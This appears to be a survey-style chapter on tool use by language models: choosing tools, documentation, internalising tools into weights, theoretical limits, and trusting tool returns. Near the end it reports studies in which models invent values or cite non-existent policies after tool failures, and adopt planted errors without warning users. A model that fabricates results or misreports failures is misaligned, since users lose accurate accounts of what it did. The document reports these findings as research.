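A search query is usually closer to the lookup case, because the facts come from the documents. Writing the query can still take thought, for example when the user describes a person without naming them and the model has to work out which clue is rare enough to search for. Hallinan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of fully documented search tools and questions whose answers are hard to find. It answered 27.8% of them. Some of the failures may have come from misreading the results, but access to a good index was clearly not enough.

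The choice of tool can matter a great deal even when the call contains almost none of the solution. In another of their tests, a model played chess by sending the position to one of three chess engines and playing the move that came back. The engines had Elo chess ratings of 1200, 1800 and 2400. With documentation, GPT-5 picked the strongest engine every time and played at about 2341. Without it, GPT-5 picked that engine on about a quarter of its moves and played at about 1572. Because the engines supplied every move, the difference of nearly 800 points came from the choice of engine.

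### Unfamiliar and renamed tools

Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B can choose from a short list of clearly different tools by reading their descriptions, so their skill is more than a memory of particular tools. When Wu and colleagues renamed their 15 tools `tool_00` to `tool_14` but kept the descriptions, Qwen and Llama still chose correctly every time, and Gemma's accuracy fell from 100% to 80%.

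Narrow training can weaken this ability. Lv and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on their 12 map tools, one by imitating correct examples and one by reinforcement learning. They then replaced the tool names with random identifiers, or kept a familiar name but changed the tool's description to forbid its use. The imitation-trained copy called the wrong tools more often and lost more accuracy. When the description forbade a tool, accuracy fell by 29.8 points for the original model and 50.4 points for the imitation-trained copy. They suggest that imitation ties a call to a familiar name, while reinforcement learning penalises a model that ignores the description.

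The training data matters at least as much as the method. Altering 30% of the imitation examples, by rewording names and descriptions and adding unexpected errors, reduced the loss to 4.1 points. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained only on correct tool use favoured tools that resembled those in its training. Training that included trying tools out helped most with unfamiliar tools.

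Changing how an interface is organised seems to be harder for models than renaming its parts. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, wrote the same simulated household action in three ways:

```
Go(receptacle="drawer 1")
NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")
ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")
```

The middle version only changes the names. The last version also merges 13 tools into five, so the model has to pick a tool and then an action within it. Models trained on the original version with one-line descriptions did well on that version but much worse on the merged one. Models trained with fuller descriptions and a running list of valid tools did better on the merged version. These additions helped less when they were introduced only after training. However, the list comes from the simulator, so it also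 gives the model part of the answer during the test.

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, found much smaller effects. On 300 tasks, renaming or reordering the arguments lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 0.7 points, altering the descriptions lowered it by 1.3, and adding one distracting tool lowered it by 4.7. But each task originally offered only one tool, so the model had to choose between tools only when the distractor was added. The result therefore shows that this model can fill in renamed arguments, but is little evidence of how well it chooses among renamed tools.

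Most of the damage was also easy to repair. With all the changes combined, the model failed 22 tasks it had previously passed, and in 20 of them the call was visibly invalid or incomplete. When the harness checked each call and sent back a list of errors, the model recovered 19 of the 22.

Better names can help too. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes a method that improves small models' performance by renaming tools to be closer to the names in the models' training text, such as `ascii_converter` for a tool called Figlet. The skill may depend partly on familiar words, but three people with software development experience also found the new names clearer on average, so the models may have benefited from better labels, as a newcomer to the tools would.

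### Missing and mistaken documentation

A model can choose the right tool and follow its documentation exactly, yet still fail because the documentation is wrong. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) found schemas in StableToolBench, a common benchmark, that left out required arguments, listed unsupported ones or gave the wrong type. A model's score on such tools will therefore include some failures caused by errors in the benchmark.

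When Hallinan and colleagues hid the function names and all information about arguments, but kept the descriptions of what each function did, GPT-5 kept calling the functions with no arguments and scored zero. They then let it try the functions while a second copy of GPT-5 read the record of calls and errors and rewrote the documentation. After two or three rounds on average, the score rose to 0.86, compared with 0.95 with the original documentation.

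The improvement came from new text in the context, which GPT-5 itself produced by experimenting and drawing conclusions from the errors. A test that allows one attempt with poor documentation measures only part of what the model can do with a few tries.

### Moving documentation into the weights

Knowledge of a tool can also move from the context into the weights. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 23 tools for monitoring industrial equipment. The tool descriptions took up about 2,200 of the 2,400 tokens in each prompt. The researchers removed the descriptions from the prompts and trained a small set of added weights on about 1,700 examples, which a larger model with access to the descriptions had helped write.

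They scored each plan's choice of tools with F1, which combines the share of the plan's tools that were correct with the share of the correct tools that the plan included. On 30 new tasks, Gemma 4 E4B scored 0 without the tool descriptions and 0.47 with them. After training, it scored about 0.65 without them. Because the prompt no longer contained the tool names, they must have come from the model's weights.

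This doesn't show that documentation works better in the weights than in the context, because the training also taught the model how to plan this kind of task, and the researchers did not test the trained model with the descriptions restored. Their other runs suggest that the planning mattered a good deal. On a five-point rating of plan quality, the model scored 2.59 after training only on facts about the tools and 3.90 after training only on example plans. The untrained model scored 2.88 with the descriptions in its prompt. The training therefore probably gave the model something closer to practice in using the tools than to a stored copy of their descriptions.

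The move lowered accuracy on 100 general multiple-choice questions from 84% to 67% for Gemma and from 75% to 46% for Qwen3-4B, which had the same training. In *Factored Agents*, Roth, Hidey and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. GPT-4o decides what to do and writes the request in plain English, and a small model that has memorised the tools' formats turns it into a call, so the skill of writing a call is split between two sets of weights. Compared with having GPT-4o write the formatted call itself, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the small model raised success on simulated retail tasks from 37% to 45% but lowered it on airline tasks from 29% to 25%.

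Knowledge in the weights can also go out of date. One tool that Lv and colleagues used in training returned a ticket price multiplied by 0.5. In a later test, they changed the factor to 0.1 and updated the tool's description to match. The imitation-trained model tended to keep using 0.5, even though the new factor was in its context.

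## What the tool adds that the weights lack

Even a model with excellent tool-calling skill can't reach some answers without the tool. Since 2025, researchers have proved several theorems about this limit, measuring it by the probability of writing the right text, the number of tokens needed, the number of weights, or the amount of working memory. These theorems concern *expressive power*, meaning what a model could do with suitable weights. They don't establish that training finds such weights, so evidence about trained models has to come from experiments.

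### Guessing a hash

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) use a model's *support*, which is the set of texts *y* that the model has a probability *p*(*y* | *x*) above zero of writing, given a prompt *x*. This includes almost every text, because language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability. Lin and Xu therefore also use *empirical support*, which contains only the texts whose probability reaches some threshold ε, such as one in a million.

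The idea comes from research on the limits of reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers makes some texts more likely and others less likely, but it can't make a model write a text that it had no chance of writing before. Lin and Xu set out to prove that a tool can make such texts possible.

Their proof imagines a random oracle, a device that answers each new input with *m* random bits and repeats those bits whenever the same input comes back. (Hash functions such as SHA-256, which turns any file or sentence into 256 bits, are practical imitations.) Suppose the prompt asks for the oracle's output on a certain sentence. A model with the oracle as a tool sends it the sentence and copies the reply. The same model without the oracle can only guess, and a guess is right with probability 2^(−*m*). The rest of the text is the same in both cases, so

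chance without the tool = chance with the tool × 2^(−*m*)

With *m* = 256, the last factor is about one in 10^77. If the model writes the right call and copies the reply correctly nine times in ten, its probability of success is 0.9 with the tool and about 8 × 10^(−78) without it. Any sensible threshold ε falls between the two, so the correct text is in the model's empirical support only when it has the tool.

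The equation separates the tool's contribution from the model's unusually clearly. The factor 2^(−256) is the tool's contribution and is the same for every model. The 0.9 is the model's, since the model has to make the call, send the right sentence and copy 64 hexadecimal digits without error. In the formula from the opening section, the oracle raises *r* from 2^(−256) to 1 and leaves *c*, *s* and *u* unchanged.

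The tool's share is this large only because the reply is so hard to guess. Lin and Xu informally extend the argument to search engines, where a model's chance of reproducing a result without the tool falls exponentially with the amount of information in the result. A weather service supplies much less information. If ten temperatures were equally likely in San Francisco that afternoon, a model without the service would still guess the right one a tenth of the time.

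Lin and Xu's theorem states that the tool only adds to a model's empirical support, but they prove this for plain support, by arguing that a model can always decline to call the tool. That argument fails for empirical support, which has a threshold. Suppose a model writes a certain correct solution one time in 100 without tools, but calls a tool on 90% of attempts when it has one. The written solution may then appear only one time in 1,000, and a threshold of one in 500 would exclude it. The theorem strictly requires only a threshold and a problem for which no solutions are lost, and it is possible to choose these, but in general tools can remove solutions from a model's empirical support. For example, Zeng and colleagues' models got worse at easy arithmetic problems when they had an interpreter.

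### Long working and short programs

Unlike a random oracle, a real hash function follows a fixed, public procedure. A model that knows the procedure could in principle work through it in writing instead of guessing. The obstacle is then the length of the working, and Lin and Xu give a separate argument for this.

Two texts count as equivalent if they solve a problem by the same core algorithm, so each group of equivalent texts represents one strategy. A strategy is in a model's *feasible support* under a budget of *B* tokens if the model has some chance of writing a text that uses the strategy and stays within the budget. The budget covers the prompt, the model's own writing and everything that passes to and from the tool.

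A Python loop that tests every number from 1 to 10 million takes a few dozen tokens, and hardly more if the upper limit grows. Writing out the tests in text takes at least one token each, so they can't fit into a budget of 16,384 tokens. For any budget, there is a problem size at which the written working no longer fits but the program does. At that size, a model with an interpreter can use every strategy that a text-only model can, and at least one more.

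However, the result is about strategies, and a problem may have several. A model without tools can count the multiples of 7 among those 10 million numbers in one line, by dividing to get 1,428,571. The budget also excludes the interpreter's running time, so a loop that would take a thousand years counts as feasible. And because any chance above zero is enough, a strategy is in a model's feasible support even if the model would write the necessary program only once in a trillion attempts, which is far from competence.

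### Competition mathematics with and without Python

In an experiment, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, with a Python interpreter available, and measured its pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. The test problems came from two years of the AIME and from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection from which they kept the 512 hardest problems that a program could grade reliably.

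| Problems | Attempts per problem | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hardest | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hardest | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

The differences on the AIME at 256 attempts are two and three problems out of 30, so the larger Omni-MATH set is more informative. There, the model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the text-only model never solved in 256 attempts, and failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve.

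It is less clear how much of the gain comes from Python. Lin and Xu did train a text-only version of Qwen3-8B by the same method, and they plot its accuracy beside the tool model's over the course of training. But for the pass@*k* results they describe the tool model as "RL trained" and the text-only model simply as Qwen3 8B. The comparison thus appears to set a model with both a tool and extra training against a model with neither. Some of the 79 problems may have become solvable through the extra practice in mathematics, or through better tool-calling skill. (Training can enlarge the set of problems a model solves with an unchanged tool, as *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports for questions that need more than one search.)

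This choice can reasonably be defended at 256 attempts. Earlier research on text-only models found that reinforcement learning raises the success rate of a single attempt, but that the untrained model often overtakes the trained one when both get many tries. If the same is true here, plain Qwen3-8B is the stronger text-only baseline at *k* = 256, which makes the comparison strict. But this defence relies on a finding from other experiments, and it doesn't cover single attempts, where extra training usually helps with or without a tool.

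The uncertainty matters most for the result Lin and Xu consider most important. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 to 5 by how much a standard algorithm would help with it. Even on the least computational problems, rated 2.5 or below, the model with Python was about 9 points ahead at 256 attempts. They conclude that the interpreter does more than calculate. But an interpreter should help least on these problems, so extra training is the most plausible rival explanation there.

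The sample solutions do show how Python could help with a fairly abstract problem. In one, the model had to find the largest number λ with a certain property. It found √3 as a candidate by working through a simple case, then used Python to compute the roots of several other polynomials. None contradicted the candidate, so the model had some evidence for √3 before it went on to an algebraic argument. In another, the model had to count the pairs (*m*, *n*), each up to 100, for which a polygon with *m* sides of one length and *n* of another fits in a given circle. It reduced the geometry to a single equation, then wrote a program that used the equation to check all 10,000 pairs and returned 940. Without the interpreter, those checks would not have fitted in the 16,384 tokens allowed for each answer.

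In a further run, Lin and Xu changed the training to favour early calls. On AIME 2025, the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and the first call came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, but accuracy stayed the same within statistical error. One or two calls apparently gave most of the interpreter's benefit on these problems.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter baselines on a different kind of task. It tests Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop an image or measure something in it. The researchers also ran each model with the same weights but told it not to write code. They then trained a text-only model on material from the same source as DeepEyesV2's training data, with the tool steps rewritten as ordinary reasoning. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with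 tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of these two alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

The corresponding figure for Lin and Xu's Omni-MATH problems is 81%, since the text-only model solved 341 of the 420 problems that the model with Python solved. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because one comes from 256 attempts and the other counts success by either of two alternatives. The tasks also differ, because a program that checks 10,000 cases gives the model information it did not have, while a crop often adds little to a picture the image model can already see.

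### Facts in the weights and facts in a database

Some tools supply facts instead of computation, and the burden of working without them can be measured. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares models that memorise facts with models that look them up. The paper was titled *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory* at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the paper, a fact has a name, an attribute and a value, such as Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany. The memorising model has to answer "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?" from its weights. The other model writes a request for the birthplace, receives "Germany" from a database, and puts it into a sentence.

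The limit on memorising follows from counting. A model with *P* weights of *b* bits each can exist in at most 2^(*bP*) different versions. If it is to be able to memorise any table of facts whatever, there must be at least one version for each possible table. With *N* names, and *V* possible values for a given attribute, the number of tables is the product of all the *V*s, raised to the power *N*. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

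*P* ≥ (*N* / *b*) × (sum of log2 *V* over the attributes)

Twice as many names therefore need at least twice as many weights.

To test this, Houliston and colleagues invented people with four attributes: a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). They trained small transformers (the design behind most large language models) from scratch, with 2,000 to 600,000 weights, and looked for the smallest that could recall 95% of a given table. The memorising models needed about 8.14 more weights for each additional fact.

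The straight line agrees with the theorem, but its slope is much steeper than the theorem requires. The four attributes contain 31.2 bits per person, or 7.8 bits per fact. If each weight could use all 32 bits, a quarter of a weight per fact would be enough. The measured figure is roughly one bit per weight, so a trained network reaches its limit long before the limit given by the counting argument. Houliston and colleagues cite an estimate of about two bits per weight for language models in general.

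A model that can query a database does not need more weights to cover more people. Houliston and colleagues prove this by designing a transformer by hand, with at most eight layers and a number of weights that grows with the square of the number of attributes. The transformer recognises the attribute from the fixed words around the name ("Where was", "born?"), writes the matching start of the query, copies the name from the question, and then copies the value from the database's reply into the answer. None of these steps depends on who the person is, so the same weights work for ten people or ten million, provided that questions follow the fixed patterns, names are short enough to fit in the context, and the database is correct.

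The trained models learned a general lookup skill only when they had enough facts to learn from. Up to about 1,000 facts, models with the database needed more weights as the table grew, just as the memorising models did. These models did worse than one that always returned the same value when Houliston and colleagues gave them a database of unfamiliar facts. They had learned the particular table, even though they could have used the database throughout. Beyond about 1,000 facts, the number of weights needed levelled off and the models could also query new databases. The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, so it doesn't show that learning this skill takes some variety in the training data.

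Larger models that already know language learn to query quickly. Houliston and colleagues took six existing models, with 135 million to 8 billion weights, and trained them on between 500 and 50,000 of the invented facts. The models learned to write the database query in fewer than 20 training steps, however many facts there were, while memorising took longer as the number of facts rose. Memorising more facts also lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible end to a passage, most of all in the smaller models. Scores hardly changed in the models that learned to query. Querying made answers slower and training somewhat unstable, and the researchers dealt with the instability by stopping training early.

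Memorising takes the most weights when the facts are unrelated. When Houliston and colleagues made members of a family share a birthplace, address and occupation, the memorising models needed fewer weights, because a rule could replace many separate entries. Under a related theorem in *T1* (2025), a study of small models that check their own work with tools, a model that verifies sums doesn't need to store any of the addition table if a tool can test whether *a* + *b* = *c*. But addition also follows a rule, which schoolchildren learn instead of the whole table, so the tool saves much less storage than the full table would take.

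### Moving a tool inside the model

A model without a tool may also need more working memory. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) study models that read a text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed number of bits. A model with *B* bits has at most 2^*B* possible states, and its current state must record anything it will need later. State-space models such as Mamba, which some developers use instead of transformers to save compute, work this way.

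Zubić and colleagues begin with a tool that stores a single bit. The bit starts at 0 and flips for each 1 in the input, so its final value gives the input's *parity*, which is whether the number of ones is even or odd. For the input 1011, the bit goes to 1, stays at 1, goes back to 0 and ends at 1. If the model then sends the command `query`, the tool returns 1, for odd.

A model can do without this tool by storing the bit in its own state. If it had eight states before, it now has sixteen, each of which pairs an old state with a 0 or a 1. When it reads a 1 from the input, it flips its bit. Where it would have sent `query`, it uses that bit and continues as if the tool had replied. Its output is the same as with the tool on every input, and it needs one extra bit of memory.

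The same construction works for any tool with finitely many memory states, commands and replies. If the tool has *M* memory states, a model can absorb it by adding about log2 *M* bits, rounded up, plus a small constant. For a tool with 1,000 states, that is about 10 bits. Such a tool may make a model faster or easier to build, but it doesn't expand the range of tasks that models of this kind can do.

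Zubić and colleagues point out that a small memory is not enough to make a tool absorbable. A hypothetical tool that reads a computer program and reports whether it will ever stop needs to store only one bit, but no algorithm can compute that bit for every program. A tool that accepts a command of any length and does an unlimited amount of work on it causes the same problem, even if it stores nothing between calls. The theorem therefore also requires the tool to handle its input and commands in small steps.

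### Comparing two long strings

A tool with unlimited memory can let a model with a fixed amount of internal memory carry out any algorithm, even when the tool's commands are very simple. Zubić and colleagues consider an endless tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. The model can read the current cell, write to it, or move one cell left or right. Together, the model and the tape work as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer.

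A simple task shows what the tape adds. The input is two strings of *n* bits with a separator between them, such as 010#011, and the model has to decide whether the strings are the same. Without the tape, the model needs at least 2^*n* states. For *n* = 3, there are eight possible first strings. If the model had only seven states, two different strings, say 010 and 011, would leave it in the same state at the separator. It would then give the same answer for 010#010 and 011#010, even though only the first pair matches.

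With the tape, one small model can do the task for every *n*. It marks the first unmarked bit of the first string, stores its value, and moves to the first unmarked bit after the separator. It compares the two bits, marks the second, and returns to the first string to repeat the process. It outputs "different" at the first mismatch and "same" if it runs out of bits. It needs to store only one bit and its place in this routine, however long the strings are.

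The difference is smaller in practice than 2^*n* suggests, because that many states take only *n* bits of memory. A model with a few thousand bits to spare could compare strings of a few thousand bits unaided, and it needs the tape only for strings longer than its memory. The tape is also slow. To compare two strings of 1,000 bits, the model would make about two million moves between them, each a separate tool call. The theorem doesn't limit the number of calls.

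The tape only stores symbols. The rule for comparing the strings, including the order of marking, moving and checking, is in what Zubić and colleagues call the model's fixed description. With the same tape and a different rule, a model could sort or count the bits instead. They also prove that a model with a tape can run any machine of *B* states with working memory that grows only as fast as log *B*, but the fixed description, which holds the machine's program, grows as *B* log *B*. The tape reduces the working memory the model needs but doesn't supply the program, which in a trained network would mostly be in the weights.

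It is uncertain how far this applies to today's large language models. Zubić and colleagues cover recurrent models with finite precision and leave transformers for later work. A standard transformer can attend to every earlier token in its context, so its memory grows with the text. For the comparison task, it could attend to both strings directly, and its own written working can serve as something like a tape. When it runs out of context, external storage helps it too, as does the short program in Lin and Xu's argument about token budgets.

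*To Infinity and Beyond*, earlier work at Apple by Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), examines whether training finds a rule for using external memory. It proves that models with fixed memory must fail at tasks whose answers keep getting longer, even if they can write out their reasoning or make a single tool call. If the models can call a memory tool any number of times, suitable training examples can teach them any such task that is computationally tractable, at any length. In one experiment, a Mamba model trained to add numbers of up to five digits using an external memory could then add 1,000-digit numbers. The gain was smaller on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

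The training examples in these experiments showed long addition step by step, so the model only had to learn that method well enough to keep applying it. This supports the division suggested by the tape, with storage outside the model and the procedure in the weights. The experiments don't show how often a model trained without such examples would learn the procedure.

### Which tools could a model absorb?

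Together, these results suggest what a model would need to replace various tools. Zubić and colleagues leave the analysis of practical tools such as calculators and search engines to future work, so the calculator and database rows below extend their reasoning and are not theorems they proved.

| Tool | Could a model with fixed memory replace it? | Main cost of doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Parity tool | Yes | One bit of working memory |
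| Pocket calculator | Yes | About 100 bits of working memory, and weights that can do the arithmetic |
| Database that never changes | Yes | Weights in proportion to the number of unrelated facts |
| Endless tape | No | No fixed amount of memory is enough |
| Live weather service | No | The information doesn't exist at the time of training |

The calculator example shows that the working memory needed to replicate a tool may reveal little about how hard the tool is to replicate. Three registers of ten digits each have 10^30 possible contents, ignoring signs and decimal points, so storing them takes about log2(10^30), or 100, bits. That is very little for a modern network. But the network also needs weights that compute the right product or quotient from those contents, and the theorem doesn't limit how many weights that takes or guarantee that training will find them.

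A database that never changes needs even less working memory, because nothing has to be carried over between queries. Absorbing it means writing every entry into the model's fixed description, and Houliston and colleagues' result shows how many weights that takes. Taken separately, the two theorems would give very different impressions of the same tool.

An endless tape is a mathematical convenience. A real computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has a finite number of states, so by the same logarithm a model could absorb that memory using about 128 billion bits. For real storage, then, whether a model could absorb a tool depends on how many bits that would take.

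Researchers who speak of "internalizing" tools usually mean that training moves knowledge about the tools into the weights, while the tools still do their own work when the model calls them. This is the case in *TInR* (2026) and in Shemla and colleagues' experiment. A model trained this way and then cut off from its tools would still write the right call but would get no result.

Extra weights and memory cannot replace the live weather service, and the model has little basis for checking the service's reply because it could not have worked out the answer itself.

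## Reading and trusting what the tool returns

A model has to interpret the text a tool returns and determine whether to rely on it. It can therefore give a wrong answer by misreading or rejecting a correct result, or by accepting a wrong result over correct information it already had.

*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model ignoring a correct tool result. The task was to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The model's own reasoning gave 18, and its Python program gave the correct answer, 17. The model had written a good program and the interpreter had worked, but at the last step it answered 18. The researchers examined four models on four sets of maths problems, and cases like this made up at least 15% of the wrong answers in every combination.

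The formula in the opening section gives a model no credit for surviving a wrong return. To include this, let *d* be the chance that the model rejects a wrong return and still reaches the right answer. Once the model has made the right call, its chance of success is

*r·u* + (1 − *r*)·*d*

To read tool returns well, a model needs both a high *u* and a high *d*. Raising one tends to lower the other, because a model that doubts more returns will also doubt some correct ones.

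### Wrong returns from three tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools and secretly altered what the tools returned. For web search, they asked 418 factual questions and rewrote the results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current one. For document summaries, the model called a sub-agent, another language model that returned a summary without the source text. One altered summary said the paper *Attention Is All You Need* used convolution instead of attention. For arithmetic, the model used a code executor, and the researchers multiplied or divided every number it printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2 and reversed the sign half the time.

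They then counted how often the planted error appeared in the final answer, both overall and for items that the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adopted the error | Adopted it on items the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

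Larger commercial models also had this problem. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 49% and 59% of the errors.

The tool returned the wrong text in every case, but how much the models could have done about it varied. In arithmetic they could usually have found the answer without the tool, so adopting the error was largely a failure of reading. With the sub-agent, they adopted 24.0% of the false claims about older papers and 55.4% of those about papers published after their training. For the newer papers they had little except the summary, and a careful person with the same summary would often have made the same mistake, so most of that failure came from the sub-agent.

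The content of the planted answer had some effect on whether the models adopted it. In web search, adoption fell to 12.6% when the answer was unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

Some models also detected the problem and adopted the error anyway. When two Qwen models adopted an altered number from the code executor, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases. This count is loose because it includes remarks about rounding or formatting, but the reasoning also contained the correct value in 73% and 64% of cases. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that adopted an error included a warning to the user.

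### Failures with and without an error message

Some tools fail without returning any answer at all. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 requests for values held in fictional internal systems, such as a bank balance, and made sure that the tool never supplied the value. In a signalled failure, the return said that the call had failed. In an unsignalled failure, it reported success but contained nothing usable:

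```
{"status":"ok","data":{"value":#Zx!!}}
```

The analysis covered the 688 requests that fell within the tool's described purpose. An answer counted as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it declined but blamed a policy or limitation that did not exist. With a prompt typical of deployed systems, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers after signalled failures. After unsignalled failures, an average of 18.8% of its answers were dishonest, ranging from 3.5% when the return broke off early to 45.3% when "[REDACTED]" replaced the value.

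A return that reports success without supplying a balance shows a defect in the tool or in the software around it. But `#Zx!!` is plainly not a bank balance, so a model that invents a figure at that point has misread the return. (The dishonest answers also include ones that simply repeat `#Zx!!` to the user, who would probably see that something had gone wrong.)

An error message doesn't always stop a model from stating a wrong answer as fact. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models multi-step tasks with real files and databases, and made a chosen call fail. When the system denied permission to read a file, 15.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact and 78.1% with an honest failure. The difference from the zero in Sethi and colleagues' experiment is probably partly due to the tasks. Kaynar and colleagues always left another route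 to the answer, so a model that couldn't read the file could look elsewhere and make a mistake there.

Returns with missing data did more harm, and 38.3% of those runs ended in a false answer. In one, the model received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported revenue of 32,000, when the true total was 48,750. The tool is more responsible for this failure than for the `#Zx!!` one, because half a table can look complete.

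In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often six models notice faulty tool returns. The models treated the return as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where nothing had gone wrong, so the wrong values raised the rate by only 32 percentage points.

Sometimes a tool works correctly but the text describing its result leaves out facts the model needs. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research system at the Pilsudski Institute in New York whose tools searched correctly but printed results that omitted, for example, the fact that the search had a limit. Adding the missing facts substantially reduced unsupported claims for three of four kinds of omission. In one test, models acting as verifiers accepted a wrong answer 90 times out of 90, but rejected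 it all 90 times once the harness gave them the relevant facts, which showed that they could read the results well enough.

### Errors that the model could have checked

In *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), the model can still find the correct answer when a tool returns a wrong one. The benchmark has 118 data-analysis tasks on small tables, and the model attempts each task once with accurate returns and once with an altered one. One task asks for the store with the highest revenue. The tool should return Store B with $450,000, but the altered return gives Store A with the same amount. The table still lists $450,000 beside Store B, so the model can find the error by looking at the rows.

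The researchers ran a GPT model in three different harnesses. Its success rate was 92% to 99% when the tool returned accurate results and 59% to 67% when the results were altered, a drop of 26 to 39 points across harnesses. The true effect is larger, because in 14% to 26% of the altered runs the model never made a call that triggered the alteration. The tool introduced the error, but the model could have corrected it from a table with a few rows.

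Checking helps only if the check returns accurate evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an 89% success rate on the altered tasks in a single run. Running the task again and taking the second answer raised this to 100%, while asking the second run to verify the first answer gave 90%, or 97% with a checklist. The plain rerun did so well partly because the alteration happened only once, so later calls returned accurate data. In a more controlled version on 24 tasks, a fresh attempt succeeded 48 times out of 48 and a review of the earlier work succeeded 47 times when the new evidence was accurate. When the researchers altered the new evidence as well, neither approach ever succeeded.

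Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which any return might be altered. In 101 of them, the model made a relevant check and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of those 101 trials, the tool misled the model twice, because every relevant check also returned altered data.

### A correct answer before the call

*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a tool's output changes a model's belief, by asking for the model's answer just before and just after the call. The model was Qwen3-VL-30B, which answers questions about images and can call tools for tasks such as reading text or detecting objects. Another model judged a sample of the tools' outputs against the images. In 309 cases the output was wrong and Qwen's earlier answer was right. Qwen switched to a wrong answer after reading the output in 43 of these cases, or 13.9%.

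Liu and colleagues call this a rough estimate, because two runs of the annotation disagreed on 35% of the sampled calls about whether the output was correct or could be verified. The figure also has no baseline for comparison. Of all 15,782 calls, 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one, but the total includes calls where the model was already wrong. If the model was right before 70% of its calls, it lost a right answer after about 14% of those, counting correct and incorrect outputs alike. The 43 cases therefore can't show that the wrong outputs caused the switches.

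A controlled experiment by the same group is more convincing. They chose objects that were definitely in a picture and replaced a detector's output with a line of text saying it had not found the object. The model then gave an average probability of 0.142 that the object was visible, compared with 0.993 when the inserted report was accurate. Telling the model to distrust outputs that contradicted the image raised the 0.142 to 0.461 and barely changed the result for accurate reports. The failure is partly the model's, because it gave one false line from the tool more weight than the picture.

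### When deferring is reasonable

Most of these experiments plant errors in what the tool returns, but a model that normally works with reliable tools has good reason to trust their output. Suppose a model gets nine sums in ten right on its own, while a Python interpreter returns a wrong result once in 10,000 runs. If their errors are independent and the two disagree, the interpreter is about 1,100 times as likely to be right as the model. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, a model that trusted the interpreter was assuming it was correct, which is nearly always true outside the test.

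The expression *r·u* + (1 − *r*)·*d* shows when checking is worthwhile. A model that accepts every return succeeds with probability *r*. A more careful model that uses 97% of correct returns properly (*u* = 0.97) and recovers from 80% of wrong ones (*d* = 0.80) would do better only if the tool is wrong more than about 3.6% of the time.

Tools other than interpreters can be wrong more often than that. *RSure-Agent* (2026), a study of models that analyse satellite images, reports observation error rates of 22.7%, 41.3% and 39.8% on three benchmarks. The tools gave no sign of these errors, and at least 82% of them carried through.

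A model that knows little on its own can do better by trusting even a fairly poor tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several pages. The model scored 44.8 for overlap with the correct answer when the search results were accurate, 22.3 when the search returned no evidence, and 4.7 when it returned the wrong passages. If each question got either all accurate or all wrong results, trusting every result would give a higher average score than having no evidence until about 56% of questions got wrong results.

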